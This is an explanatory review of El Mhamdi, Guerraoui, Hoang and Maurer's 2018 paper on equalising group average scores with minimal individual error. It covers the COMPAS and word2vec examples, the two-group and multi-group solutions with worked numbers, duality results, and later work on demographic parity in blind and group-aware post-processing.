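# "Removing Algorithmic Discrimination (With Minimal Individual Error)" by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hoang and Maurer

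## The debate over biased scores before June 2018 and the problem the paper set

*Removing Algorithmic Discrimination (With Minimal Individual Error)* (2018) is a short theoretical paper by El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui, Lê Nguyên Hoang and Alexandre Maurer, four computer scientists at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It is about score functions, which are rules that give each person a number, such as a credit score or a risk score. The same rule can give two groups, such as men and women, different average scores. El Mhamdi and his colleagues ask how to change the rule to make the averages equal while moving each person's score no more than necessary.

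El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hoang and Maurer posted the paper on arXiv in June 2018. A journal version with the same title appeared in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2022 (volume 923, pages 47–55). The 2018 text contains theorems and no experiments, so its real-world cases serve only as motivation. Two of these cases, a criminal risk score and a set of word vectors, come from a public debate about biased algorithms that had begun about two years earlier, and the paper's descriptions of both need some correction.

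### The COMPAS figures

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 to predict whether they will re-offend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. It treated any score above the "low" band of 1 to 4 as a prediction of higher risk, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

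El Mhamdi and colleagues take four percentages from this work: 45% for black and 22% for white defendants with a high-risk label, and 28% and 48% for those with a low-risk label. They word these as shares of the people who got each label, as if 45% of the black defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk had stayed out of trouble. ProPublica measured something else. It started from the people who did not re-offend and asked how many of them had a high-risk label, then did the reverse for those who did re-offend. (Its figure for white defendants is also 23%, not 22%.) The raw counts that ProPublica published for 7,214 defendants allow both calculations:

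| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among those who did not re-offend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk label, among those who re-offended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Did not re-offend, among those with a higher-risk label | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Re-offended, among those with a low-risk label | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

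The upper two rows are ProPublica's error rates. The lower two are the rates that the 2018 paper's wording describes, and they reverse the comparison between the groups: a high-risk label was wrong slightly more often for white defendants than for black ones. The paper's sentence, taken literally, means that the label was wrong twice as often for black defendants, which is false. ProPublica found instead that black defendants who would not re-offend were about twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who would not re-offend.

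The figures in the lower rows are also less reliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which put the overall re-offending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error changes any figure that starts from the label but barely affects the error rates in the upper rows.

Much of the dispute over COMPAS came down to which pair of rows ought to be equal. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) contains an argument that ProPublica's gaps follow directly from using a score without predictive bias on groups that re-offend at different rates. The arithmetic is short. Write r for the share of a group that re-offends, v for the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and m for the share of re-offenders whom the score misses. Then the false positive rate, meaning the share of non-re-offenders who get a high-risk label,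 is

r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If v and m are the same for both groups, the false positive rates still differ by the ratio of the first factors. In ProPublica's data, these factors are 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so a gap of about 1.6 to 1 would remain even if the label were equally reliable for both groups. Somebody therefore has to choose which equality matters, though the gap can still harm people in the group with the higher rate.

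El Mhamdi and colleagues choose neither. They require equal average scores, which guarantees nothing about either pair of rows. COMPAS also seems to fail this condition, because ProPublica found that white defendants' scores bunched at the low end while black defendants' scores spread evenly across the scale. That difference would have suited the paper's problem better than the error rates it quotes.

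### The word2vec example

The other example is the equation "doctor − man + woman = nurse". Word2vec is a program that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies: "king − man + woman" lands near "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this to vectors trained on Google News and got sexist answers, such as that father is to doctor as mother is to nurse. They also described how such vectors could bias a search engine's scores, so that it might rank John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students even if the pages differed only in the name.

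The equation in the 2018 paper is weaker evidence than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the standard code cannot return any word in the query, so "doctor" can never be the answer, however unbiased the vectors are. On the Google News vectors, the standard method returned "gynecologist" when they used "man" and "woman" in the query, and "nurse" when they used "he" and "she". When they allowed input words as answers, the same method returned "doctor" in both cases.

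Nissim and colleagues accept that the vectors contain human biases, and one of the formulas they tested, designed by Bolukbasi and colleagues, returned "nurse" for the he/she query even with the ban lifted. They object to using analogies to measure bias. The concern behind the 2018 example is still valid, though the equation is a poor demonstration of it.

### Group fairness, individual fairness and where to intervene

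By 2018 researchers had two broad ideas of what makes a system fair. Group fairness compares groups as wholes. Its best-known form is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires the rate of favourable decisions, or the whole distribution of scores, to be the same in every group. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness a mathematical form. They assume a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan. A classifier M gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and the requirement is

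D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The hard part is d. Somebody has to decide who counts as similar, and Dwork and colleagues admit that this is among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

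They also argue that statistical parity is not enough. A firm can interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately pick weak ones, then cite their failure as a reason not to hire from that group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add an objection that matters a lot for the 2018 paper. If two groups default on loans at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor of default.

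Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, distinguish three stages at which bias can be corrected. Pre-processing changes the training data, as Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) did in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* when they altered people's recorded attributes until nobody could predict group membership from them. In-training correction changes the learning algorithm, for instance by adding a penalty for prejudicial outcomes. Post-processing changes only the trained model's output.

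Hardt and colleagues provide the standard example of post-processing. They take any trained score and combine it with the person's group to derive new decisions. Their target, "equalized odds", requires that among people with the same true outcome, each group gets favourable decisions at the same rate. In the COMPAS table, this means the groups have equal rates in the upper two rows. A perfect predictor always meets the target. Among the decision rules that meet it, they pick the one with the smallest expected loss, which for yes-or-no predictions they find by solving a small linear program (minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints). To build the rule, they need data on true outcomes, such as who defaulted.

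### The problem as the paper states it

El Mhamdi and colleagues start from a set S of profiles. A profile x is all the information the scoring system has about a person, and the score function f gives each profile a number f(x). The density p_i(x) describes how common profile x is within group i. The same profile can occur in both groups but be common in one and rare in the other.

A group's average score weights each profile's score by how common the profile is. With three profiles it is

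p(x₁)f(x₁) + p(x₂)f(x₂) + p(x₃)f(x₃),

and in the paper's own illustration this sum comes to 3.8. For a continuous range of profiles an integral takes the place of the sum. With two groups, "no discrimination" means that both averages are equal, a condition best called mean parity. It is weaker than demographic parity. If everyone in one group scores 5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 10, the averages match. A lender who accepts only scores above 7 would still turn away the whole of the first group and accept half of the second.

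The task is to replace f with a corrected score h that satisfies mean parity. This is easy if nothing else matters, because giving everybody the same score does it at once and makes the score useless. So the authors add a cost, the individual error, which is the largest change to any profile's score:

max |f(x) − h(x)|, taken over all x in S.

They look for the correction h that achieves mean parity with the smallest individual error. That error always has a crude upper limit. If scores run from 0 to 10, for example, giving everyone a 5 produces parity with an individual error of 5, so the best correction has an error of at most 5.

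Individual error compares a person's new score with the same person's old score, while individual fairness compares two people. The two are related, because if no score moves by more than e, two people who started with equal scores end up at most 2e apart. But individual error is measured only against the old score, so if f was unfair to someone to begin with, a small individual error keeps most of that unfairness in place.

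El Mhamdi and colleagues adjust the output and leave the learning alone because they treat the score as a black box, a system whose outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. COMPAS is a fair example, since Northpointe computes its scores from 137 questions and, as ProPublica reported, does not publish the calculation. An outsider cannot retrain such a system but can add points to its scores or subtract them. The corrected score h depends only on the profile, so two people with the same profile get the same score whatever their group. The method is therefore attribute-blind, unless the profile itself records group membership.

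The method needs each group's density, meaning how common every possible profile is in that group, and nobody can list this when a profile contains dozens of answers. El Mhamdi and his colleagues therefore propose describing each group with a generative model, which learns from examples to imitate the distribution they came from. If the model's estimates of how common certain profiles are turn out to be wrong, averages that match under the model will not quite match among real people.

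In a footnote, El Mhamdi and colleagues leave aside whether removing group discrimination is desirable at all. For someone who has already decided that the averages should be equal, their result gives the change that disturbs individuals least. They do not answer Hardt and colleagues' objection about the perfect predictor, because it concerns whether the averages should be equal in the first place.

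### Whether the paper was the first

In the 2018 abstract, El Mhamdi and colleagues write that they address the problem of correcting group discrimination in a score function while minimising individual error. In the journal abstract, they add that they do so "for the first time".

The main difficulty for that claim is the work of Calmon and colleagues. A year earlier, they had set up an optimisation that limits how strongly outcomes depend on group membership and also caps the distortion of each person's record. With no cap, one could reach perfect parity by replacing each person's record with a random one from the population. They apply the cap separately to every combination of group, attributes and outcome, explaining that a limit on average distortion could permit very large changes to people with rare profiles. The same worry leads El Mhamdi and colleagues to measure the largest change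 rather than the average. Calmon and colleagues also tried their method on real data, including ProPublica's COMPAS dataset. The 2018 paper cites their work, listing it twice in its references.

The two problems still differ. Calmon and colleagues transform the data, so their guarantee covers the dataset and not directly the scores of a model later trained on it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of reference sheets on bias-mitigation methods, makes the same point. Calmon and colleagues consider yes-or-no outcomes, and their transformation is partly random, so the cap normally holds on average over the random draws. They fix the cap in advance and minimise the overall change to the data's distribution, whereas El Mhamdi and colleagues minimise the largest individual change.

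Older work by Dwork and colleagues also comes close. Under the name "fair affirmative action", they had already described a way to force statistical parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible. Their method matches members of one group to members of the other so that the average distance between matched people is as small as possible, which still allows a few bad matches. They also mention in a footnote that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students, which is a simple group correction of a numerical score.

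Hardt and colleagues had already corrected finished scores for group discrimination while minimizing expected loss. The 2018 paper minimizes a different quantity and uses a different fairness condition. It wrongly classes their method among those that act during learning, although they stress that the method is applied after learning and requires no change to training. This error understates how much work on post-processing existed in 2018.

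The phrase "for the first time" is defensible only for the exact problem of adjusting numerical scores so that groups have equal averages, while keeping the largest change to any individual's score as small as possible. None of these earlier works poses that problem. The broader claim to be the first to correct group discrimination while protecting individuals from large changes is wrong, and the clearest counterexample is the work of Calmon and colleagues.

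## The 2018 solution: two groups, many groups and a cap on error

For two groups, El Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple, exact solution in which everyone whose profile is more common in the higher-scoring group loses a fixed number of points and everyone else gains the same number. For three or more groups they give no such formula, but they show that a linear program can approximate the best correction as closely as desired. They also solve the reverse problem of bringing the groups' average scores as close together as possible when there is a limit on how far any score may move.

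### Two groups

Write B for the gap between the two averages and A for the total difference between the two densities:

B = ∫ (p₁(x) − p₂(x)) f(x) dx

A = ∫ |p₁(x) − p₂(x)| dx

A is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. Let u(x) be +1 where p₁(x) > p₂(x) and −1 elsewhere. The corrected score is

h = f + k·u, with k = −B/A.

Adding k·u changes the gap by k·∫(p₁ − p₂)u. This equals kA, because u has the same sign as p₁ − p₂ wherever the two densities differ. The new gap is therefore B + kA, which is zero.

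El Mhamdi and colleagues describe this as a uniform bonus-malus "on the zones where each population is a majority". "Majority" here refers to shares within each group, not headcounts. If 30% of a group of 10,000 have some profile and 40% of a group of 100 have it, the profile belongs to the small group's zone, even though 3,000 people with it come from the large group and only 40 from the small one.

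The proof that no correction does better takes one line. If adding some other v(x) to the scores also closes the gap, then

|B| = |∫(p₁ − p₂)v| ≤ ∫|p₁ − p₂|·|v| ≤ max|v| · A,

so max|v| is at least |B|/A, which is |k|. The line also shows that the best correction is essentially unique. The inequalities become equalities only if v equals k·u wherever the densities differ. On profiles that are equally common in both groups, the formula moves scores for no benefit, and leaving them alone would work just as well.

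The least individual error is thus the gap divided by twice the total variation distance. For a given gap, it grows as the groups become harder to tell apart. When the groups overlap heavily, most of a bonus meant for one group also reaches the other, so the bonus has to be large to close the gap. A rule that could see group membership would take half the gap from each member of one group and give half to each member of the other. Its error would be |B|/2. The attribute-blind rule's error is that amount divided by the total variation distance.

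Even then, the error cannot exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, because giving everyone a score of 5 would never produce a larger error.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three profiles:

| Profile | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7 | 9 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |

The old averages are 7.4 and 6.2, so B = 1.2. The shares differ by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so A = 0.6 and k = −2. Profile X, which is more common in group 1, loses two points, while Y and Z gain two points each. Both averages are now 7.4.

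X started two points ahead of Y and ends two points behind. All profiles in a zone move by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But a profile that loses points falls behind any profile that gains points and started less than 2|k| below it, which is four points here. Z started five points below X, so it stays below. If the score predicted loan repayment well, swapping X and Y makes it a worse predictor.

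The correction also hurts some of the people it is supposed to help. A fifth of group 2 has profile X, and these people lose two points although their group had the lower average. Half of group 1 gains two points, but the group's average stays at 7.4 because its gains and losses happen to cancel.

With a pass mark of 8, only X passed under the old score, so the pass rates were 50% for group 1 and 20% for group 2. Under the new score only Y passes, and the rates are 30% and 40%. Group 2 now has the higher pass rate, and nobody who passed before still passes.

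Another problem arises when profiles vary smoothly. Suppose a profile is just an income, and incomes just below a certain amount are slightly more common in group 1, while those just above it are slightly more common in group 2. The scores of two applicants with almost the same income and original score can then end up 2|k| further apart than before. The individual fairness condition of Dwork and colleagues is meant to prevent such jumps.

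The formula can also push scores outside their original scale. If Y had started at 9 out of 10, k would be −1⅔ and Y would end at 10⅔. Capping Y at 10 while still equalising the averages raises the minimum individual error to 1.8.

The best correction is unique when every profile has different shares in the two groups, as here, so anyone who wants equal averages and cares only about the largest change has to accept these effects. Someone who cared about how many people's scores change would choose differently. The 2018 solution changes everyone's score by two points. Taking four points from X alone also makes the averages equal, at 5.4, and leaves 65% of people with their old scores if the groups are the same size.

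### Many groups

With two groups, a bonus for a profile either narrows the gap between their averages or widens it. With three or more, the bonus moves each group's average by a different amount, so a change that brings groups 1 and 2 closer together may push group 3 further away. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this the entanglement of the populations.

Their general version starts with a target average y_i for each of the n groups. Mean parity is the case where all the targets are equal, but they need not be. Group i's average has to rise by

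b_i = y_i − ∫ p_i(x) f(x) dx,

where a negative b_i means a fall. They then divide the set of profiles S into m cells and give everyone in a cell the same change. Let w_j be the change in cell j, and let v(i,j) be the share of group i whose profiles lie in that cell. The linear program is:

minimise γ, subject to

−γ ≤ w_j ≤ γ for every cell j,

Σ_j w_j v(i,j) = b_i for every group i.

Here γ is the upper limit on all the changes, so minimising it minimises the individual error. The program has m + 1 unknowns, 2m inequalities and n equations, and standard software solves such problems quickly unless m is enormous. If the shares v(i,j) are right, a solution meets the targets exactly. Coarse cells make the individual error larger than necessary, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that fine enough cells bring it arbitrarily close to the true minimum.

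In the example, suppose both averages must be 6.8, halfway between the old ones. Then b₁ = −0.6 and b₂ = 0.6. With one cell per profile, the program gives changes of −7/3 for X, 1/3 for Y and 7/3 for Z. The individual error rises from 2 to 2⅓ because the averages must now be equal at a set level. The earlier solution left the level free and ended up at 7.4. A user who does not care about the level can make the common target another unknown in the program.

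Two of the three changes are at the limit, and this is typical. *Anti-sparse coding for approximate nearest neighbor search* (2011) reports a theorem by Fuchs about this kind of minimisation. With m unknowns and d independent equations, m − d + 1 of the unknowns equal plus or minus the maximum. With 1,000 cells and three groups, 998 cells get the full change. Minimising the largest change therefore means that nearly everybody gets a change of that size.

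### A cap on the change

In the reverse problem, someone sets a cap ε on the change to any score, and the program looks for the correction that leaves the averages closest to their targets. The second program minimises δ subject to

−ε ≤ w_j ≤ ε for every cell j,

−δ ≤ Σ_j w_j v(i,j) − b_i ≤ δ for every group i.

δ is the largest distance between any group's new average and its target. This program always has a solution, since changing nothing satisfies the cap. The first program has none if the targets conflict, for instance if two groups have identical profiles but different targets.

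In the example, with a cap of 1 and both targets at 6.8, the best changes are −1, 1/7 and 1. The worst distance from the target falls from 0.6 to 12/35, or about 0.34. The three corrections compare as follows:

| | X | Y | Z | Group 1 average | Group 2 average | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7.4 | 6.2 | none |
| Equal averages at any level | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2 |
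| Both averages at 6.8 | 6.67 | 7.33 | 6.33 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.33 |
| Changes capped at 1 | 8 | 7.14 | 5 | 7.14 | 6.46 | 1 |

With the cap, X stays ahead of Y. For two groups and no target level, a cap of ε reduces the gap by εA until the gap is gone, which follows from the one-line proof above. A cap of 1 would cut the gap from 1.2 to 0.6, with scores of 8, 8 and 5. The program's answer leaves a slightly larger gap of 0.69 because the program is also designed to keep both averages near 6.8.

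### How hard the general case is

El Mhamdi and colleagues conjecture that the general case is intractable, and they leave open how best to choose the cells. If a profile consisted of answers to the 137 questions behind a COMPAS score, and each answer could only be yes or no, there would be about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ possible profiles, too many for any computer to give each its own cell.

An older piece of mathematics changes the picture. Take any n numbers λ₁, …, λ_n, one per group, and any correction v that meets the targets. The argument for two groups carries over almost unchanged:

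|Σ λ_i b_i| = |∫ (Σ λ_i p_i) v| ≤ max|v| · ∫|Σ λ_i p_i|.

Every choice of the λ's therefore gives a lower bound on the individual error. The duality theorem adds that the best of these bounds is exact, provided the targets do not conflict:

least error = max over λ of |Σ λ_i b_i| / ∫|Σ λ_i p_i|.

In *Solutions from Chapters 5 and 6, Math 116*, a set of worked exercises, Cook and McElroy (2005) quote the general theorem for any finite number of linear constraints from a textbook by Luenberger. They also describe the solution. With the λ's at their best values, and their signs chosen so that Σ λ_i b_i is positive, the correction is a full bonus wherever Σ λ_i p_i is positive and a full malus wherever it is negative. This is the two-group solution with a weighted sum of densities in place of p₁ − p₂. When the level of the averages is free, the λ's must also add to zero. For two groups that leaves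 only λ = (1, −1) and its multiples, and the formula becomes |B|/A.

In the example with both averages at 6.8, the best choice is λ = (−4, 3). The weighted sum is −1.4 at X, 0 at Y and 0.4 at Z, so the bound is 4.2/1.8, or 7/3, the same as the linear program's answer. X gets the full malus and Z the full bonus. Because the sum is zero at Y, the rule doesn't determine the change there, but it must be 1/3 to meet the targets.

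Mathematicians call this the L-problem of moments, the problem of finding a function that never exceeds L in size and has prescribed integrals against certain given functions. According to Golinskii, in *Scientific Legacy of Ya. L. Geronimus*, Akhiezer and Krein found the smallest possible L in the early 1930s for a version with trigonometric functions. Geronimus then reached the answer by duality, and two years later Krein extended the principle to general normed spaces. Golinskii gives the example of a body that must start at rest at one point and come to rest at another in a fixed time, with the smallest possible peak acceleration. It should accelerate at a constant rate for half the time and brake at the same rate for the other half, which is the same kind of solution as a uniform bonus and malus.

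Much of this literature deals with polynomials. Putinar's *Extremal solutions of the two-dimensional L-problem of moments, II* proves the sign rule for them and shows that the solution is unique, since a nonzero polynomial is zero only on a set of zero volume. Group densities can cancel over a whole region, so the solution may not be unique in that case, but the formula for the least error still holds. *Superresolution of principal semi-algebraic sets* (2020) notes that Krein and his collaborators had already studied versions with other functions in place of powers of x.

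A related theorem from statistics bears on the reverse problem. Suppose each profile must get either the full bonus or the full malus that the cap allows, and the aim is to raise one group's average as far as possible while holding the other groups' averages at chosen values. By a lemma of Neyman and Pearson, it is enough to give the bonus where that group's density exceeds a fixed weighted sum of the other groups' densities, so here too a few constants determine what every profile gets. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, proved that a best set of profiles to receive the bonus exists whenever any set meets the constraints, and that under a mild restriction every best set has this form.

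*Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019) uses the same approach. It derives a corrected score from a small set of multipliers under several fairness constraints, including equal average scores, but minimises a different loss.

These results weaken the conjecture considerably. A solution of similar form does exist for n populations, although El Mhamdi and colleagues still write in the abstract of the 2022 journal version that entanglement "does not allow a similar analytical solution". The solution lacks an explicit formula for the λ's, so a computer has to find them by minimising ∫|Σ λ_i p_i| while holding Σ λ_i b_i at 1. This is a convex problem in n unknowns, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

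Duality also partly answers the question about cells. A cell reduces accuracy only if Σ λ_i p_i changes sign inside it. If the sum is zero only on a negligible set of profiles, two cells are enough, one where it is positive and one where it is negative. Finding the boundary between them is the hard part, and it amounts to finding the λ's.

The integral can still be very hard to compute, but this is already true for two groups. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2022) proves that computing the exact total variation distance between two groups is #P-complete even when profiles are made of independent yes-or-no answers, which is about the simplest case. That makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody expects a fast algorithm for that. The gap B can be trivial to compute, for example when the score depends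 on a single answer, and then anyone who knew k exactly could easily calculate A. So the exact formula for two groups is also too hard to compute in general when profiles are long. The difficulty comes from the number of profiles, and these results don't tie it to the number of groups.

Approximation is much easier in some cases. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives a randomised method for independent answers that gets within any chosen percentage of the true distance, in time that grows with the square of the number of questions. Approximation is harder when answers depend on one another, as real answers do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that this kind of guarantee is NP-hard to achieve for Bayesian networks, a standard model of dependent variables, even when each variable depends directly on at most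 two others.

A weaker guarantee, with a fixed absolute error instead of a percentage error, is still feasible if one can draw random profiles from each group and compute how common a given profile is in that group. Some generative models allow both. One can then estimate ∫|Σ λ_i p_i| for any number of groups by drawing profiles from a mixture of them, without using cells. Scoring a new applicant requires only the densities at that applicant's profile. The estimate is least useful when the groups are nearly identical, because A is then close to zero and a small absolute error in A causes a large error in k.

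## What fairness research from 2018 to 2026 says about the approach

The 2018 correction is based on how common a person's profile is in each group and never uses the person's actual group. Other researchers had criticised this indirect approach before the paper appeared, and later work has shown that some of its side effects are unavoidable.

### Parity without using group membership

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use group membership to train a classifier that does not take it as an input. These methods aim for equal rates of favourable decisions from a rule that formally treats everyone alike. The 2018 correction involves no training, but it also requires data about the groups to build and only a profile to apply. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not cite this paper, which came out seven months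 before theirs.

Lipton and colleagues make three points against blind methods. If the other features fully reveal a person's group, a powerful enough method can reconstruct it and make the same decisions as a rule that uses it openly. If they reveal it only partly, the method favours people who look like members of the favoured group, so it discriminates within groups on features irrelevant to the task. And for any given acceptance rates, no blind rule is more accurate than one with a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds accept the members of each group most likely to succeed, so a blind rule that accepts anyone else must reject a stronger candidate in favour of a weaker one from the same group.

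They demonstrated the second problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. An existing blind method nearly equalised the hiring rates, with women's at 105% of men's, by giving weight to hair length. Several women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got before because their hair was short, while some long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs.

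Another test used about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme at a US university. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other features hardly revealed gender, and a model that used them to predict it scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Even so, five of the 43 students the blind method newly rejected were women, all with features more typical of men. The method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's and could go no higher. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and could reach about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

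That ceiling comes from an approximation in the method they tested. The 2018 correction has no such limit, but it does also harm atypical people. In the three-profile example, a rule that used actual membership would need to move scores by only 0.6 points instead of 2. Unlike the blind correction, it would keep the order within each group and would not lower the score of anyone in the lower-scoring group.

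Adding hair length to the profile would make the blind correction look much better. Suppose that 90% of group 2 and 10% of group 1 have long hair, regardless of the rest of their profiles. The original score ignores hair, so the gap between the averages is still 1.2, but the groups are now easier to tell apart and A rises from 0.6 to 1.6. The individual error drops from 2 to 0.75. The best correction now gives 0.75 points to everyone with long hair and takes 0.75 from everyone else, so the 10% of group 2 with short hair lose points only because of their hair.

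Adding a feature that the score ignores can never raise the minimum individual error, because it leaves B unchanged and cannot reduce A. Lipton and colleagues warn that blind methods give people an incentive to collect features that predict group membership, even if these features don't help predict the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues more broadly that methods designed to shrink a measured disparity ignore its causes and may worsen the injustice they are meant to address.

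### When a rule cannot use membership

Separate thresholds are not always an option. Lipton and colleagues set "legal considerations aside" when they list the advantages of such thresholds, and US employers may not discriminate by protected characteristics under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, add that the protected attribute may be unavailable when someone needs a score. El Mhamdi and colleagues also had such cases in mind, such as profiles that are written biographies and don't clearly state gender or race.

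The practical reason is stronger. A decision-maker must know each person's group to apply separate thresholds, but can estimate the group densities from a sample of people whose group is known.

The legal reason is weaker, because US law also covers intentional discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. Lipton and colleagues argue that a rule that reconstructs group membership from other features should be no less suspect than one that uses it directly. They concede that blind methods fit the idea of designing a fair test in advance, which they link to the US court ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The 2018 correction picks its bonuses by comparing group densities, so it might not be protected in court even though it never uses an individual's group membership.

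### From equal averages to equal distributions

Later mathematical work mostly requires demographic parity, meaning that the same share of each group passes any cut-off. The worked example showed that equal averages don't guarantee this.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the best such score when each person's group is known. They minimise the average squared error, so a few large changes are acceptable if most are small. For someone in group 1, the solution is

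g(x, 1) = q₁ f(x, 1) + q₂ t(x, 1),

where q₁ and q₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and t(x, 1) is the original score of the person who holds the same rank in group 2.

Suppose group 1 makes up a quarter of all job candidates and group 2 makes up the rest. The candidate at the 70th percentile has a predicted salary of 40,000 in group 1 and 60,000 in group 2. Both candidates then get 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 60,000 = 55,000. The group 1 prediction rises by 15,000 and the group 2 prediction falls by 5,000, which keeps the average squared change low because the larger change applies to fewer people. A rule for keeping the largest change small could give both candidates 50,000, changing each prediction by 10,000.

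This solution preserves the order within each group. It also needs much less information than the 2018 correction, because it uses the distribution of scores in each group, a curve over a single number, instead of the density of every possible profile. That distribution can be estimated from a sample of people without knowing their outcomes. The gap between two groups' distributions is the largest difference in the share of people below any given score. Whatever the original score, the expected gap after correction is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 10,000 people from each group, this bound is 0.06.

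Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on five datasets about crime, law school, young people's grades and university performance. With random forests as the underlying model, their error was about 12% higher on average than that of a leading fair method, and the remaining gap between the groups was about 53% smaller. The increase in error is larger when their method is compared with no correction. On the crime data, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.08, but the squared error rose by 65%, from 0.020 to 0.033.

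### Corrected scores when the group is unknown

Divol and Gaucher keep demographic parity and squared error but remove the group from the input. For two groups, they prove that the best corrected score depends on only two properties of a profile. One is the original prediction, and the other is a quantity Δ(x) proportional to

P(group 1 | x)/q₁ − P(group 2 | x)/q₂.

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p₁(x) − p₂(x) divided by the profile's frequency in the whole population. It therefore has the same sign as the 2018 paper's u(x), so the two solutions sort profiles the same way. Only the newer correction uses the size of Δ(x).

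Much of this difference comes from the choice of what to minimise. Under the 2018 condition of equal averages, the correction that minimises the average squared change is proportional to Δ(x). In the three-profile example with groups of equal size, X loses 2.45 points, Y gains 0.82 and Z gains 1.91. The average squared change falls from 4 to 3.44, while the largest change rises from 2 to 2.45. Profile Y, which is only slightly more common in group 2, gets a small bonus instead of a full one. When the densities vary smoothly, this correction also avoids sudden jumps between nearly identical applicants, because Δ(x) passes gradually through zero.

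However, no choice of cost function avoids these reversals of order. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original prediction violates demographic parity and no one's group can be determined with certainty from their profile, then every blind score that satisfies parity changes the order of some people within a group. They note that this could harm highly qualified members of protected groups.

Equal averages are a weaker condition and can sometimes be achieved without changing the order. This is impossible in the three-profile example, because any blind correction with equal averages must satisfy h(X) = (h(Y) + 2h(Z))/3, so X cannot keep a higher score than both Y and Z. It is also impossible whenever the higher-scoring group does at least as well at every cut-off. If the other group does better at some cut-off, a correction that keeps the order exists, but the 2018 method isn't designed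 to find it.

A single corrected score may not suit every decision either. For a yes-or-no decision with cut-off y, the best blind rule under demographic parity accepts a profile when f(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x), where κ depends on y. Divol and Gaucher construct a population in which this rule rejects some profiles at a low cut-off and accepts them at a higher one, so no single score can produce the best decision at every cut-off. This problem does not arise when the rule can use group membership.

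Their result gives no explicit formula and covers only two groups. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) provides an algorithm for any number of groups. The algorithm needs good estimates of the outcome and of the probability that a person with a given profile belongs to each group. It restricts scores to a grid of evenly spaced values and requires each value to be about equally common in every group. For a fixed grid, this is a linear program like the 2018 one, except that it divides up the scores instead of the profiles.

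They then smooth the program and solve it in small steps, each using one randomly drawn profile without an outcome. The solution needs only a few constants for each combination of group and grid value, however many profiles exist. El Mhamdi and colleagues had expected the computation for their own problem to grow with the number of profiles. The drawback is that scores are partly random, so two people with the same profile can get different scores.

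| | Fairness condition | Cost minimised | Needed to score a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | Equal or chosen average scores | Largest change to any score | Profile and group densities |
| Chzhen and colleagues (2020) | Same distribution of scores | Average squared error | Profile and actual group |
| Divol and Gaucher | Same distribution, two groups | Average squared error | Profile and group probabilities |
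| Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan | Nearly the same distribution on a grid | Average squared error | Profile and group probabilities |

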